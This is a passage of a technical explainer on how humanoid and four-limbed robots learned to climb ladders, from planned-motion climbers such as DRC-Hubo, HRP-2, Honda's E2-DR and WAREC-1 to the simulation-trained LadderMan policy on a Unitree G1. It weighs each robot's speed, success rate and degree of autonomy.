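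Σ *f*ᵢ + *mg* = 0

Σ (*r*ᵢ × *f*ᵢ) + *c* × *mg* = 0

The first equation requires the forces to add up to zero, so the robot doesn't start to fall. The second requires the same of their turning effects, so it doesn't start to tip. Friction or grip strength limits each *f*ᵢ, so a posture that satisfies both equations still won't work if it needs a foot to push sideways harder than friction allows.

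The forces at the hands and feet also determine how hard the joints have to work. If *q* is the list of joint angles, the torques are:

τ = *G*(*q*) − Σ *J*ᵢ(*q*)ᵀ*f*ᵢ

Here *G*(*q*) is the torque needed to hold up the robot's limbs and body against gravity. Each matrix *J*ᵢ relates small joint movements to movement at contact *i*, and its transpose, *J*ᵢᵀ, converts a force there into torques at the joints. The planner must find a posture that keeps every torque in τ within its motor's limit. The robot can move a hand only if the planner can also find such a posture with that hand's force set to zero.

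A quasi-static climb is slow, but the robot can stop at almost any point without falling if the planned contacts hold. This gives software or a person time to check each move.

The second part of the method is a compliance controller, which lets a joint give way a little when something pushes on it. DRC-Hubo's team used it on the arms to absorb small errors in calibration, in the model and in how the robot followed its commands.

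If a hand meets the ladder 1 cm sooner than planned, an arm that behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 20,000 newtons per metre pushes with 200 newtons, which could knock the robot off balance. At 1,000 newtons per metre, the push is only 10 newtons. These stiffnesses are illustrative, but they show why a robot with several hands and feet on one rigid ladder should not hold its limbs rigidly to planned positions.

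A compliant arm adapts to a rung that is slightly out of place, but it can't correct for a hand that misses the rung altogether, because nothing pushes back against the hand.

The team tested the method in simulation on a range of ladders, with disturbances and errors added. In early hardware tests, the robot climbed a ship ladder, a steep set of treads like those between decks. It later mounted, climbed and dismounted an industrial ladder similar to the one the team expected at the trials. The planner was general, since it could compute a climb from a model of a new ladder, but the team also had the chance to prepare for one particular ladder.

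The planner needs a model of the ladder, which can come from people's measurements or from the robot itself. Hauser and other colleagues worked separately on software to let a robot build the model by identifying climbable surfaces in a 3D point cloud, a set of measured positions in space such as a laser scanner produces. A climb is less autonomous when people supply the model than when the robot finds the rungs.

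### Was DRC-Hubo's climb autonomous?

Luo and colleagues' word "autonomously" fairly describes their software, which takes in a ladder model and produces all the joint movements needed to climb. The abstract of the 2014 paper uses the word more narrowly, to describe a planning and control framework.

According to the team's notes, people also did other jobs. In the video of the dry run before the trials, the operators' correction lasts fourteen seconds. The run succeeded, but it might well have failed if nobody had been watching.

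According to the caption for the fall at the trials, the operators "chose to proceed to the next step" without having seen the missed handhold. So at least at that point, the robot waited for a person to decide whether its last move had worked, instead of continuing up the ladder after one command to start. The person wrongly decided that it had.

The planner handled only one of the four jobs in question, choosing the movements. People decided when to continue and were responsible for noticing mistakes. Supervised autonomy is the right term for the climb, because it falls between the two kinds of control DARPA defined. The operators did not tell the robot where to put each limb, as in full teleoperation, but the robot did not finish the task by itself after a single instruction either.

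The fall also shows a weakness in relying on people to approve the next step, because DARPA's slow connection kept the team from seeing what they needed to make that decision. More autonomy might have helped if the robot could sense whether its hand was bearing weight, since it could then have stopped on its own. Even without more autonomy, a short message giving the load on each hand would have fitted easily into 100 kilobits per second, while usable video would not. The robot would have needed suitable sensors, and someone would have had to think of sending the reading, though the need for it is easier to see in hindsight.

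One laboratory run may be an exception to the verdict of supervised autonomy. Luo and colleagues also posted a video of it captioned "Autonomous ladder climbing with the DRC-Hubo robot", and the caption includes no mention of correction. If the robot climbed from bottom to top after one command, its movements, at least, met the strict definition of an autonomous climb in or around 2013. It is unclear from the caption whether a person approved each step. Anyone defending the claim that Figure 03 was first would have to address this run as well as the public ones.

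The operators' role in KAIST's climb is less clear. KAIST used the same strategy as the Drexel-led team, so its operators probably also approved the steps, though the two teams' controls may have differed. KAIST's robot completed the climb, but it didn't necessarily need less help, since it may have had no bad handhold for the operators to miss.

### How long the climbs took

Under DARPA's 30-minute limit, a robot that climbed nine rungs took at most 200 seconds per rung on average. DRC-Hubo, which climbed eight, took at most 225 seconds per rung.

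The real figures could be much lower than these upper limits. The 30 minutes covered the whole task, which could include getting into position and waiting for the operators. If KAIST's run took 15 to 30 minutes, as most runs at the trials did, it averaged 100 to 200 seconds per rung.

SCHAFT was faster than both Hubos, according to Luo and colleagues. It had chosen an easier way up, and its method also helped its speed because it had no handholds to check, its feet landed on fairly deep treads, and its operator was used to steering the robot in real time. Comparing the times therefore doesn't isolate the quality of the climbing software.

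### The finals had no ladder

DARPA dropped the ladder from the June 2015 finals, where the last task was to climb four stairs. Popular Science's reporter, Erik Sofge, was disappointed, and thought that climbing a ladder might have been the most technically challenging part of the competition.

In other respects the finals were harder. DARPA removed the power cords, safety belays and wired connections, and made communications worse and more intermittent. Robots had about an hour for all the tasks together, compared with four hours at the trials. Robots were originally supposed to get up without help after a fall, but teams could lift them back onto their feet for a ten-minute penalty, and most did.

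SCHAFT, which Google had bought, withdrew from the contest to work on its first commercial product. Team KAIST returned with a version of DRC-Hubo that could roll on wheels at its knees, and won the $2 million first prize by completing all eight tasks in 44 minutes and 28 seconds.

The finals would have been a much better test of autonomous ladder climbing than the trials, but they did not include a ladder. An operator could not have approved every step because the connection might have dropped halfway up, and without a belay, a missed handhold could have led to a fall. DARPA had never planned to continue the competition after 2015.

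## Which laboratory humanoids climbed ladders by planned motions?

Laboratories had worked on ladder climbing since the 1980s, and some continued after DARPA dropped the ladder from its contest. The best-documented climbers came from Japan and mostly climbed vertical ladders, where a robot cannot balance on its feet alone the way SCHAFT's did. Unlike the robots in DARPA's contest, they had no 30-minute limit or deliberately poor connection. Their teams could choose which runs to describe, so the papers are generally better evidence of how a robot climbed than of how often it succeeded.

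### The climbers before HRP-2

The earliest machine in Sun's review of ladder-climbing robots is LCR-1, which Iida, Hozumi and Nakayama described in 1989. It climbed up and down on four limbs, each ending in a motorised gripper. According to Sun, the three published few details and no climbing algorithm, so it is unclear how much an operator controlled the robot.

Yoneda, Fukuda and two colleagues reported a much more capable climber in 2008. Their robot, Gorilla-III, was 1 metre tall, weighed 22 kilograms and had the proportions of a gorilla. They called it a "multi-locomotion robot" because it could move in several ways, including swinging from hold to hold by its arms. Its maximum speed on a vertical ladder was 0.05 metres per second, which would take it up a 25 cm gap between rungs in five seconds. Sun doesn't give the number of attempts or falls.

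Gorilla-III used the voltages of its joint motors to detect when a hand had missed the rung, and then made a recovery movement. This check caught only some kinds of miss and couldn't measure how far off the hand was, but a similar one might have prevented DRC-Hubo's fall five years later.

The robot's small size probably helped. Weight tends to grow faster than strength as a machine gets bigger, so a 22 kg robot can make moves that would overload the motors of a 150 kg one.

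Neither LCR-1 nor Gorilla-III is a clear precedent for a humanoid climb. LCR-1 had four gripping limbs, with no real difference between arms and legs. Gorilla-III had both arms and legs, so it is a borderline case. Other climbers of the period were less like humans in shape. *Ladder climbing method for the limb mechanism robot asterisk* describes a six-legged machine that moves its legs to the next rungs in pairs, then lifts its body with all six. It puts its weight on the legs that can best support it, while the others touch the rungs lightly to help pinch them.

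### How HRP-2 chose its holds

HRP-2 is a humanoid about 1.54 metres tall that weighs 58 kilograms and has two arms with grippers and two legs with flat feet. Vaillant and colleagues tested it on a vertical ladder built to industrial standards. Narrow rails, loose grippers and flexible ankles made the climb awkward, and the team's software had to work around these hardware problems.

The team used a multi-contact planner, which chooses the holds before the movements between them. This suits a ladder, which has few places to hold, and where the hard part is often finding a posture in which the robot can use them.

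Before the search, a person gives the planner a model of the robot and the ladder, a starting posture, and a list of surfaces that are allowed to touch, such as a sole and the top of a rung. The search then goes roughly as follows:

1. The planner takes the current set of contacts and tries adding or removing one.
2. For each new set, an optimisation program looks for joint angles that put the hands and feet in the right places. The posture must also respect the joint limits and pass much the same checks on collisions and contact forces as in DRC-Hubo's planner.
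3. If it finds no such posture, the planner abandons that option.
4. Otherwise it adds the new set to a tree of possibilities and continues from the most promising one, usually the one whose posture is closest to the goal.

The last step matters because the number of possible sequences grows quickly with each move. If each of four limbs could go to any of three places, every move would have twelve options, and ten moves could be sequenced in about 62 billion ways. Most of these sequences are absurd, and a search that favours upward progress never evaluates them.

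Even if every posture in the plan is sound, a limb can hit the ladder while moving between them, as when a knee catches a rung. Something other than the planned postures therefore has to guide the limb from one hold to the next.

Vaillant and colleagues planned HRP-2's hand and foot placements offline, before the climb. Either a planner or a person could choose them. HRP-2 then carried out the sequence without reassessing the ladder partway up to select different rungs.

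### From holds to joint movements

The planned contacts went to a finite state machine, a program that moves through a list of stages, leaving each one when a set condition is met. For a hand, the stages might be to open the gripper, move clear of the rung, approach the next one, close the gripper and put weight on it. At each stage the program gives the robot's controller a set of tasks, such as moving the left hand to a point or keeping the body near a chosen posture.

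These tasks often conflict. The hand may not reach the rung unless the body leans, and leaning may move the centre of mass beyond where the feet can support it. HRP-2's controller resolved these conflicts by solving a new quadratic program every few milliseconds. A quadratic program is an optimisation problem with a squared error to minimise and linear limits on the solution.

Each task *k* first needs a desired acceleration, *d*ₖ. A simple rule for a hand is:

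*d*ₖ = *K*ₚ*e* − *K*ᵥ*v*

*e* is the remaining distance to the target, *v* is the hand's velocity towards it, and the two constants set how strongly the hand accelerates towards the target and how strongly it brakes. With both constants set to 4 in metric units, a stationary hand 10 cm from a rung should accelerate towards it at 0.4 metres per second squared. A hand 5 cm away and approaching at 0.1 metres per second should decelerate at 0.2 metres per second squared.

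The controller then looks for joint accelerations *q̈* and contact forces *f*ᵢ that come as close as possible to satisfying all the tasks. In a typical formulation, it minimises:

Σ *w*ₖ‖*a*ₖ − *d*ₖ‖²

where *a*ₖ is the acceleration that the robot would actually produce for task *k* and *w*ₖ is the importance of that task. If the hand's weight is much larger than the posture's, the controller lets the body lean so that the hand can reach.

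It must do this without breaking the laws of motion:

*M*(*q*)*q̈* + *h*(*q*, *q̇*) = *S*τ + Σ *J*ᵢ(*q*)ᵀ*f*ᵢ

The matrix *M* describes how the robot's mass resists acceleration, and *h* combines gravity and the effects of existing motion. The motor torques are τ, and each *J*ᵢᵀ converts a contact force into its effect on the joints, as in DRC-Hubo's calculation. The matrix *S* is needed because no motor directly moves the body through space. Six of the equations, three for moving the body and three for turning it, therefore contain no motor torque, and only forces from the ladder can balance the other terms in them. If the robot stands still, the equation reduces to the balance and torque conditions that DRC-Hubo's planner used.

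The solution must also stay within joint and torque limits. A hand or foot in contact must have zero acceleration, so the controller doesn't plan to slide it along the rung. Each foot can only push, and the sideways part of its force cannot exceed what friction allows. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, a foot pressing on a rung with 300 newtons can resist at most 150 newtons sideways.

In this scheme, the controller can leave a hand short of its target if other tasks require it, but it cannot exceed a torque limit for any task.

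The method is weakest where its solution is applied to the real robot. HRP-2's motors follow joint angles, so the software has to convert the computed accelerations into angles, and the contact forces in the solution are only predictions. If an ankle flexes or a rung is a few millimetres out of place, the real forces will differ from the predicted ones, even if every motor follows its commands exactly. This helps explain why the springy ankles could tip the robot over in the early trials.

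Noda, Murooka and colleagues (2014) allowed for such differences in *Generating whole-body motion keep away from joint torque, contact force*, which covers steep climbing with a real, life-sized humanoid. Their planner looks for movements that keep every joint torque and contact force well below its maximum, so a modest error in the model doesn't immediately overload a motor or make a foot slip.

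### How HRP-2 felt for the rung

Real rungs are rarely exactly where planned, so Vaillant and colleagues added tasks to handle errors in geometry and the particular way each gripper had to take hold.

HRP-2 has force sensors in its wrists and ankles, which allow guarded motions. The limb moves quickly to a point near the expected rung, then slowly towards it until the sensor registers a push above a set threshold. The software treats that as contact, stops the limb and adds the new hold to the controller's equations before the robot begins to rely on it.

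If the threshold is too low, the limb's own acceleration or sensor noise can look like contact, but if it is too high, the limb pushes the body away from the ladder before it stops. Contact also doesn't prove that the hold is good, since a gripper can touch a rung with the back of its fingers.

HRP-2 climbed by touch, using a ladder model supplied by people. This method corrects the distance to a rung along the direction of approach, but it can't detect that the rung is 5 cm to one side. If a limb meets nothing, the robot can tell only that something is wrong.

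Vaillant and colleagues concluded that HRP-2 had the reach and power for real industrial ladders but needed hardware changes and more robust software. They describe particular failures in the trials and give no success rate. Sun's review quotes speeds for Gorilla-III and a Honda robot, but not for HRP-2.

People supplied the ladder model and prepared the sequence of contacts or the planner's inputs, which left few decisions to the software. It computed the joint movements during the climb, so nobody had to steer the robot's hands.

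### Honda's climber reached the top and stepped off

In 2015, engineers from Honda and the University of Tokyo presented an unnamed climbing robot based on ASIMO, Honda's walking humanoid. Ackerman and Guizzo reported in *Honda Using Experimental New ASIMO for Disaster Response Research* that it climbed several rungs of a vertical ladder and moved between the ladder and a narrow catwalk in both directions. They wrote, "We've never seen a robot demonstrate this behavior before."

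Getting on and off a catwalk is hard to do with a planned motion because the robot has to shift its weight between rungs and a flat surface, with its hands and feet briefly on both. Errors from the climb also carry over. If the robot's body has rotated 2° around its feet and the software hasn't detected it, a hand one metre above the feet will be about 3.5 cm out of place.

Honda's software continuously estimated the robot's posture and adjusted the positions of later contacts to compensate for slips, rotations and other errors. For example, if the body had sunk by 2 cm, the next arm movement would have to reach 2 cm higher. This correction can remove part of an error before the limb moves, whereas HRP-2's guarded motion deals with the error when the limb arrives. Honda's correction still depends on knowing the rungs' relative positions.

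*Coarse-to-fine Humanoid Motion Planning Using COM Feasible Region*, by Nozawa, Kanazawa and colleagues, describes a planner that starts by working out the feasible region, the set of positions of the robot's centre of mass (COM) from which its contacts can keep it in balance. This reduces many conditions on forces to one condition on a single point. The planner then finds key poses that keep the centre of mass inside the region, both while a limb is moving and while it is bearing weight, and fills in the movement between them.

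The planner does not have to check every force at every moment of every possible movement, but the method is somewhat approximate, because two postures with the same centre of mass can put very different loads on the elbows or knees.

Honda's robot climbed at 10 seconds per rung in 2016, according to Sun. A 12-rung ladder would take two minutes at that rate. The robot was probably much faster than the two DRC-Hubos, but only upper limits are known for them, so how many times faster is unknown. It also climbed a vertical ladder rather than one at 60°.

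Honda named the next version E2-DR and described it in 2017. Design World's *Honda's disaster relief robot may be a future lifesaver* gives its height as a little over 5 feet 5 inches and its weight as about 187 pounds (85 kilograms). It had 33 degrees of freedom (independent directions of joint movement) and could rotate its body 180°. Its body was only 25 cm thick, which let it pass through a 30 cm gap and is also an advantage on a ladder.

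E2-DR also climbed ladders, even in the rain, and moved between the ladder and the floor. Its 1,000 watt-hour battery lasted 90 minutes, an average draw of about 670 watts, whereas the robots at the 2013 trials had needed power cords. *The Experimental Humanoid Robot E2-DR* (Yoshiike, Koshiishi and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a machine for disasters and also for routine maintenance and inspection in industrial plants, which is close to the work companies now propose for humanoids.

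Honda's humanoids therefore seriously challenge the claim that Figure 03 was the first humanoid to climb a ladder alone. They climbed steeply and fairly quickly, and E2-DR did not need a power cable. However, it is unclear whether an operator approved their steps. Ackerman and Guizzo do not mention an operator in their account of the ladder climb, but an omission from a news article is weak evidence that there wasn't one. According to Sun, Honda disclosed few details of E2-DR's climbing algorithms. Neither source gives the number of attempts or falls.

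### WAREC-1 measured the rungs as it climbed

WAREC-1, a robot from Waseda University in Tokyo, has four identical limbs, each with seven joints, and can use any of them as an arm or a leg. It is 1.69 metres tall, about the same as Figure 03, but weighs 155 kilograms. Each limb ends in a rigid piece with a hook and two grooves that fit over a rung.

Waseda University's *Disaster-response robot climbing ladders to your rescue* (2016) misleadingly called WAREC-1's predecessor "two-legged". Like WAREC-1, that robot had four identical limbs. The difference matters because hooked feet can pull on a rung, while flat humanoid feet can mostly only push. A four-limbed robot can look like a person when photographed standing upright without facing the same problem on a ladder.

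The predecessor's original software moved one limb at a time, and people had to help set the robot up. Newer software moved two limbs together and made the climb 12 times faster, according to Waseda University. But with only two limbs on the ladder during each step, the robot could fall in a new way.

With one hand and one foot on the same side holding the ladder, the robot can swing around them like a gate. The rungs have to resist this sideways turning through friction. If the supporting hand is a height *h* directly above the foot, and the centre of mass is a distance *y* to the side, Sun's equations for a slow climb give the smallest vertical load that the hand needs:

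*F* = *mgy* / (μ*h*)

Here μ is the friction coefficient. For WAREC-1's weight, with illustrative values of *y* = 10 cm, *h* = 1.2 m and μ = 0.4, the hand must carry about 317 newtons. If the robot first moves its body 5 cm towards the supporting side, this load falls by half. WAREC-1 moved its body sideways in its fastest tests to reduce this load.

The hand has to actually carry the load planned for it. WAREC-1 measured the forces on its limbs, and if the supporting hand or foot carried too little, the controller pushed that limb down until the vertical loads were nearly equal. To test the controller, the team started the robot with no load on its left hand. The robot stayed on course with the controller running, but with it switched off, the hand never took up the roughly 350 newtons it needed, and the robot rotated and failed eight seconds into the run.

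A limb's path was hard to plan because the hook has to leave one rung without catching and come down on the next from above. Sun separated the shape of the path from its timing. A limb's position at time *t* is *p*(*s*(*t*)), where *p* is a smooth curve through chosen points and *s* is the distance travelled along it. Engineers can slow the limb by changing *s*(*t*) without altering the curve that clears the rung.

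The main novelty was how the robot found that rung. Each limb carried two small infrared distance sensors with a range of about 15 cm. The limb stopped short of the rung's expected position and slightly above it, then moved forward with the sensors pointing down. The measured distance fell as the sensors approached the rung and rose once they had passed it, so the shortest reading gave the rung's position. A difference between the two sensors' readings showed that the rung was tilted. If the sensors were 10 cm apart, for instance, a 5° tilt would make their readings differ by about 9 mm. The robot then corrected the limb's position and angle before putting it down.

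### How well the rung sensing worked

Sun tested the sensing in 200 placements on a ladder with rungs 25 cm apart. WAREC-1 hooked the rung correctly in 195 of them, 186 on the first try and nine after retries. One of the nine took four tries. The retries were due to lost radio signals between the sensors and the control computer, in a room with more than 50 spectators and their phones. Five placements failed, three because of unexpected collisions and two because of human error.

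Success rates are rarely available for climbers of this period. Even with a 97.5% success rate per placement, a climb needing forty placements would succeed only about 36% of the time if the placements were independent. Sun attributed all five failures to people's mistakes, including poor motion planning. Better preparation might well have prevented them, but they still count when measuring how often the whole system worked.

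The team then fixed wooden plates to the ladder without giving the robot any data on the change. One plate put a rung 37 mm higher than expected. Another tilted it by 5° and raised it by 48 mm at one hand and 64 mm at the other.

| Target rung | Limbs moving at once | Time moving and sensing | Pauses for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 mm higher | One | 76 s | 17 s |
| Tilted and higher | One | 76 s | 9 s |
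| Tilted and higher | Two | 40 s | 6 s |

The robot completed all three runs. When it moved one limb at a time, it took 76 seconds per rung, or 85 to 93 seconds with the pauses. When it moved two limbs at a time, it took 40 seconds for two steps. Sun gives the speed as 12.5 mm per second, which implies that the robot climbed two ordinary rungs in that time, or one every 20 seconds. Honda's robot took half as long per rung, but that figure does not come from a ladder with an unexpected tilt.

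*Stable Vertical Ladder Climbing with Rung Recognition for a Four-limbed Robot* (Sun, Hashimoto, Hayashi and colleagues, 2021) later presented the planning, sensing and force control as one system. It describes such climbs as "rarely" achieved in earlier work, a more careful claim than the "first" in some recent headlines.

The pauses in the table reflect WAREC-1's reliance on an operator, who confirmed the sensor results and typed in commands. If the two sensors on a limb disagreed too much, the software showed a warning, and the limb stayed where it was until the operator had checked the situation and allowed it to move. This was a sensible form of supervised autonomy because the software flagged doubtful data, whereas DRC-Hubo's operators had to notice such problems themselves. Sun's thesis lists autonomous ladder climbing as future work.

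### Were they slow, specialised and blind?

Zhao and colleagues, who trained a Unitree G1 to climb using cameras, write that the earlier model-based climbers were slow, needed accurate models and tuning for particular ladders, and often relied on special hardware. They add that these robots largely did not use perception to correct their movements while climbing.

The criticism is weakest on speed. Ten seconds per rung is slow for a person, but not for a robot that has to check its holds on a vertical ladder. "Slow" fits WAREC-1 much better, at 76 seconds. Sensing and correction took 36 of those seconds in its one-limb runs. In its two-limb run they took 24 of the 40 seconds, so faster limbs would have removed less than half of the time. A robot that could see several rungs at once would not have to stop and scan for each one with a short-range sensor.

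The planners for HRP-2 and for DRC-Hubo, the latter described in *Robust ladder-climbing with a humanoid robot*, could in principle use any ladder that someone had modelled. The criticism that each system suited only one ladder is still partly right, because a general planner doesn't save much labour if people must measure each new ladder and adjust the grasp for its rungs. None of the reported tests on HRP-2 or Honda's robots shows them climbing a series of unfamiliar ladders.

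WAREC-1 is a limited counterexample. It coped with a rung of unknown height and tilt, but the rest of the ladder was as expected, and the sensors could detect only the nearest rung, not the side rails. Sun considered only ladders that follow the Japanese standard, which allows rung spacings from 22.5 to 30 cm, and the team had designed the hooks for such ladders. The results are therefore better evidence that WAREC-1 can tolerate a damaged or badly made ladder than that it can climb any ladder.

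WAREC-1 measured each rung and adjusted its movement before making contact in 2018, eight years before the G1's climbs, so "blind" is wrong for it. Zhao and colleagues' word "largely" allows for this exception. The criticism is more accurate for the humanoids. HRP-2 felt for the rungs, and Honda's 2015 robot corrected its contacts using estimates of its own posture, neither of which requires seeing the ladder.

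## What changed when humanoids learned to climb in simulation?

The planned-motion climbers needed people to supply a model of the ladder before the software could plan the climb. With a learned policy, most of that work happens in advance, during training in simulation. On the real ladder, the policy only has to turn the latest sensor readings into joint commands many times a second.

Vogel and colleagues showed in 2024 that climbing learned in simulation can work on hardware. Their four-legged robot with hooked feet, trained only in simulation, succeeded in 90% of its climbs on real ladders inclined between 70° and 90°. They reported its speed as 232 times the previous state of the art. But the robot relied on motion capture and a known ladder geometry instead of detecting the rungs itself.

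In June 2026, about two months before Adcock's post, Zhao and colleagues at Amazon's robotics group and four American universities reported that a humanoid had climbed three real ladders using its own camera. Their system, LadderMan, used a 1.3-metre Unitree G1 with 29 joints and no special hooks or grippers.

### One human climb, many experts

Reinforcement learning alone tends to give a humanoid movements that rely mostly on the legs, because it is hard to write a reward that makes the robot use its arms enough. Copying a person's recorded movements solves that problem, but a recording fits only the ladder the person climbed, and recording people on every plausible ladder would take a lot of work. LadderMan uses a single recording and copies it loosely.

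The recording shows a full climb on a ladder inclined at 65.5° with rungs 24.8 cm apart. The team manually marked, once, when each hand and foot was touching the ladder.

The researchers then trained several expert policies in simulation, each for one combination of ladder inclination and rung spacing. Training for each policy used 4,096 simulated robots running in parallel on one graphics processor. The policies also received information that a real robot would not have, such as its exact position relative to the ladder.

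The first part of the reward is for following the recording:

*r* = (ω/2) exp(−σ*E*ᵤ/2) + ω exp(−σ*E*ₗ)

*E*ᵤ measures how far the upper body is from the recorded movement, and *E*ₗ does the same for the lower body. The constant ω sets the size of the reward, and σ sets how quickly it shrinks as the error grows. For body pose, the team's settings amount to ω = 2 and σ = 2. An error of 0.1 in the upper body lowers the reward by about 0.10, while the same error in the lower body lowers it by about 0.36. The legs therefore stay close to the person's stepping pattern, and the arms have more freedom to reach for a rung higher or lower than the one in the recording.

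A second reward concerns where the hands and feet land. For each limb it is:

*r* = ω*ĉ* exp(−‖*P* − *P̂*‖/τ) + (1 − *ĉ*)

*P* is the position of the hand or foot, and *P̂* is its target on the rung, which the software calculates from the simulated ladder's geometry. The marker *ĉ* is 1 when the person in the recording had that limb on the ladder and 0 when the limb was moving. With the team's values of 0.3 for both ω and τ, the reward is 0.3 for a hand exactly on target, about 0.25 for a hand 5 cm off, and about 0.13 for a hand a whole rung off. When *ĉ* is 0, the reward is constant, so it doesn't affect the path the limb takes. The policy can't get that constant by letting go early, because *ĉ* comes from the recording.

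The third reward is for climbing, and it depends on the distance between the robot's pelvis, *R*, and a target pose, *G*. Zhao and colleagues print it as ‖*R* − *G*‖, which, taken literally, would pay the robot to stay away from the target. The settings in their appendix suggest that they used the same exponential form as for the other rewards:

*r* = exp(−‖*R* − *G*‖/0.5)

In that form, a pelvis 25 cm short of its target would earn about 0.61 out of 1.

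Smaller terms penalise jerky commands, slipping feet, hard footfalls and joints near their limits. A simulated attempt ends if the robot loses a required contact for more than 30 consecutive time steps, so the computer doesn't spend time on climbs that have already failed.

To find out which rewards mattered, the team trained experts for the recorded ladder, a shallower one at 55° with rungs 20 cm apart, and a steeper one at 70° with rungs 30 cm apart. Training with ordinary motion tracking succeeded only on the recorded ladder, while training with the full set of rewards succeeded on all three. Without the contact reward, training again succeeded only on the recorded ladder, and without the climbing reward it failed only on the steeper one. The team reported only success or failure for each case, so the results show that the rewards helped but not by how much.

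### Combining the experts into one policy

A warehouse robot can't be expected to have a separate policy for each ladder, or exact data on its position on one. The team therefore trained a single new policy to climb all the simulated ladders using only what the G1 can sense. The policy's inputs are proprioception, a small depth image and a command to go up or down.

The new policy, called the student, first learns by imitation, using a procedure called DAgger. The student controls the simulated robot, and the expert for that ladder provides the action it would have taken in the same situation. The student will make mistakes that the expert never makes, so training it only on perfect climbs would give it no examples of how to recover from, say, a hand that is 4 cm too low.

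Imitation has limits of its own. The experts cover only some ladders, and small errors in copying them can add up to a fall. Zhao and colleagues therefore combined it with reinforcement learning by minimising:

*L* = *L*_RL + λ*D*_KL(π_visual ‖ π_expert)

*L*_RL is lower when the new policy, π_visual, earns more of the rewards described above. *D*_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the student's choice of actions differs from the expert's. If both policies choose a joint's target angle from bell curves of the same width *s*, centred on μᵥ and μₑ, it is:

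*D*_KL = (μᵥ − μₑ)² / (2*s*²)

Halving the disagreement therefore cuts this penalty to a quarter. The team reduced λ during training, so the student mostly copies the experts at first and can later depart from them if another movement climbs better.

The real-world tests strongly support this choice. The full system completed 22 of 30 climbs, while a version trained by imitation alone completed 2 of 30.

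### Giving the policy a clean view of the rungs

The policy trained on simulated depth images, which are far cleaner than those from a real camera. Engineers often compensate by adding many kinds of artificial noise during training, each of which they must tune. LadderMan adds only a little noise, including randomly dropping 5% of the pixels, and instead improves the real images.

The G1's camera takes two greyscale pictures from slightly different positions. If a rung appears *d* pixels further left in one picture than in the other, its distance is:

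*Z* = *fb*/*d*

where *f* is the focal length in pixels and *b* is the distance between the two lenses. With illustrative values of 400 pixels and 5 cm, a rung one metre away shifts by 20 pixels, and an error of one pixel changes the estimate by about 5 cm. At half a metre the same error changes it by just over 1 cm. An error of a few pixels can therefore make a limb miss a rung.

The team passed the two pictures to Fast-FoundationStereo, an AI model that estimates depth from stereo images. The model produced depth images with fewer gaps and more consistent shapes, particularly around the rungs.

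The climbing policy ran on the G1's own computer at 50 commands a second, but the depth model ran on an NVIDIA RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card that draws a lot of power. The robot therefore presumably sent its pictures to a separate computer, which sent back depth images. This doesn't show whether a person helped, but at a work site, a lost connection could leave the robot unable to see halfway up a ladder.

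Even a clean depth image can mislead the policy, because ladders differ in their handrails, braces and supports. With a probability of 10%, the training software blanked out everything in the depth image except the rungs. This technique, which the team calls rung-focused masking, forced the policy to climb without relying on the rest of the ladder.

The simulated robot's shape also mattered. Simulators often replace limbs with simple blocks and cylinders to save computing time, which rarely causes problems on a flat floor. On a ladder, though, a shin modeled slightly too thin may clear a rung in simulation and hit it in reality, much as HRP-2's knee cover once did. Zhao and colleagues found large differences between the publicly available models of the G1 and made a more detailed one with better shins, hands and feet.

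### Real climbs on three ladders

The team tested the policy ten times on each of three ladders, from varied starting poses. One ladder was custom-built, and the other two were commercial. The team recorded the human climb on Ladder A.

| | Ladder A | Ladder B | Ladder C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclination | 65.5° | 69.2° | 64.8° |
| Rung spacing | 24.8 cm | 23.1 cm | 25.5 cm |
| Rung length and width | 60 × 8 cm | 28 × 8 cm | 30 × 20 cm |
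| Full system | 9/10 | 6/10 | 7/10 |
| Imitation only | 2/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| Raw depth from the camera | 3/10 | 0/10 | 2/10 |
| No rung-focused masking | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |

The robot succeeded in 13 of 20 climbs on the two ladders that were new to the system, so it can use ladders other than the one in the recording, though it often fails. With ten trials per ladder, the differences between 9, 7 and 6 successes could easily be due to chance.

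The large differences between versions are harder to attribute to chance. Masking mattered most, which is surprising because it affected such a small share of training. The team attributes this to rails they had not modelled interfering with the policy, and a policy that has learned to locate rungs partly from the rails could well fail on every real ladder. But if each row comes from a single training run, an unlucky run could exaggerate the effect of whatever that version lacked.

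The climbs were short. In a side-by-side comparison, the robot went three rungs up and three rungs down in 19.3 seconds, while a person took 18.2. Over the three ladders, the robot averaged about 3.4 seconds per rung and the two people, a man and a woman, about 3.2. This is impressive for a humanoid, but the comparison makes the robot look a little better than it is, because three seconds per rung is a leisurely pace for a healthy adult. Still, the robot's speed shows that a humanoid no longer has to stop for a long check at every rung.

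A taller ladder would give the robot more chances to fail. If each trial was a three-rung climb with twelve contacts, a success rate of 22 in 30 implies that about 97.4% of contacts succeeded. At that rate, the robot would climb a ten-rung ladder about 36% of the time. If each trial also included the way down, the implied success rate per contact is higher, and the robot would climb ten rungs about 60% of the time. Both estimates assume that the contacts are independent and equally risky, which they probably aren't, since mounting the ladder and turning back at the top have their own difficulties.

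### How much did vision help?

In simulation the team could test many more ladders. They combined four inclinations, from 55° to 70°, with six rung spacings, from 20 to 30 cm, and ran 100 attempts on each of the 24 combinations. They also varied the size of the rungs and used both round and rectangular ones.

The policy succeeded more than 95% of the time on the ladders that suited it best. A "blind" policy, tested for comparison, had no camera and followed recorded motion in the usual way. Its success rate peaked at 49% on ladders similar to the one in the recording and was close to zero on most others.

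Vision probably doesn't account for the whole gap. The blind policy used a different training method, so it also lacked LadderMan's experts and its rewards for adapting to new ladders. A fairer test of the camera would keep the full training method and remove only the depth images. Even so, a policy with no information about a ladder has to find the rung spacing by touch, and it may be too late to adjust once a foot has missed a rung.

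The real trials partly match the simulation. The robot completed nine of ten climbs on Ladder A, which at 65.5° is slightly steeper than the 55° to 65° range in which the policy did best in simulation. It failed three times on Ladder C, even though that ladder's angle is within the range and the policy also handled its rung spacing well in simulation. Something else, such as the material or the unusually wide rungs, may have caused those failures.

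These results provide little evidence about climbing vertical ladders, because the real ladders were all between about 65° and 69°, where the hands pull little or not at all. Zhao and colleagues write that they evaluated the policy mainly on ladders of up to 75°, but the steepest angle for which they give a success rate is 70°. They say that vertical ladders would need larger contact forces and perhaps a different way of climbing.

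### What people did during LadderMan's climbs

The project page by Zhao and colleagues shows a person using a keyboard to tell the robot whether to climb up or down. The policy controlled the arms and legs, using the depth images to place them. No one had to mark the rungs on a screen or approve each step.

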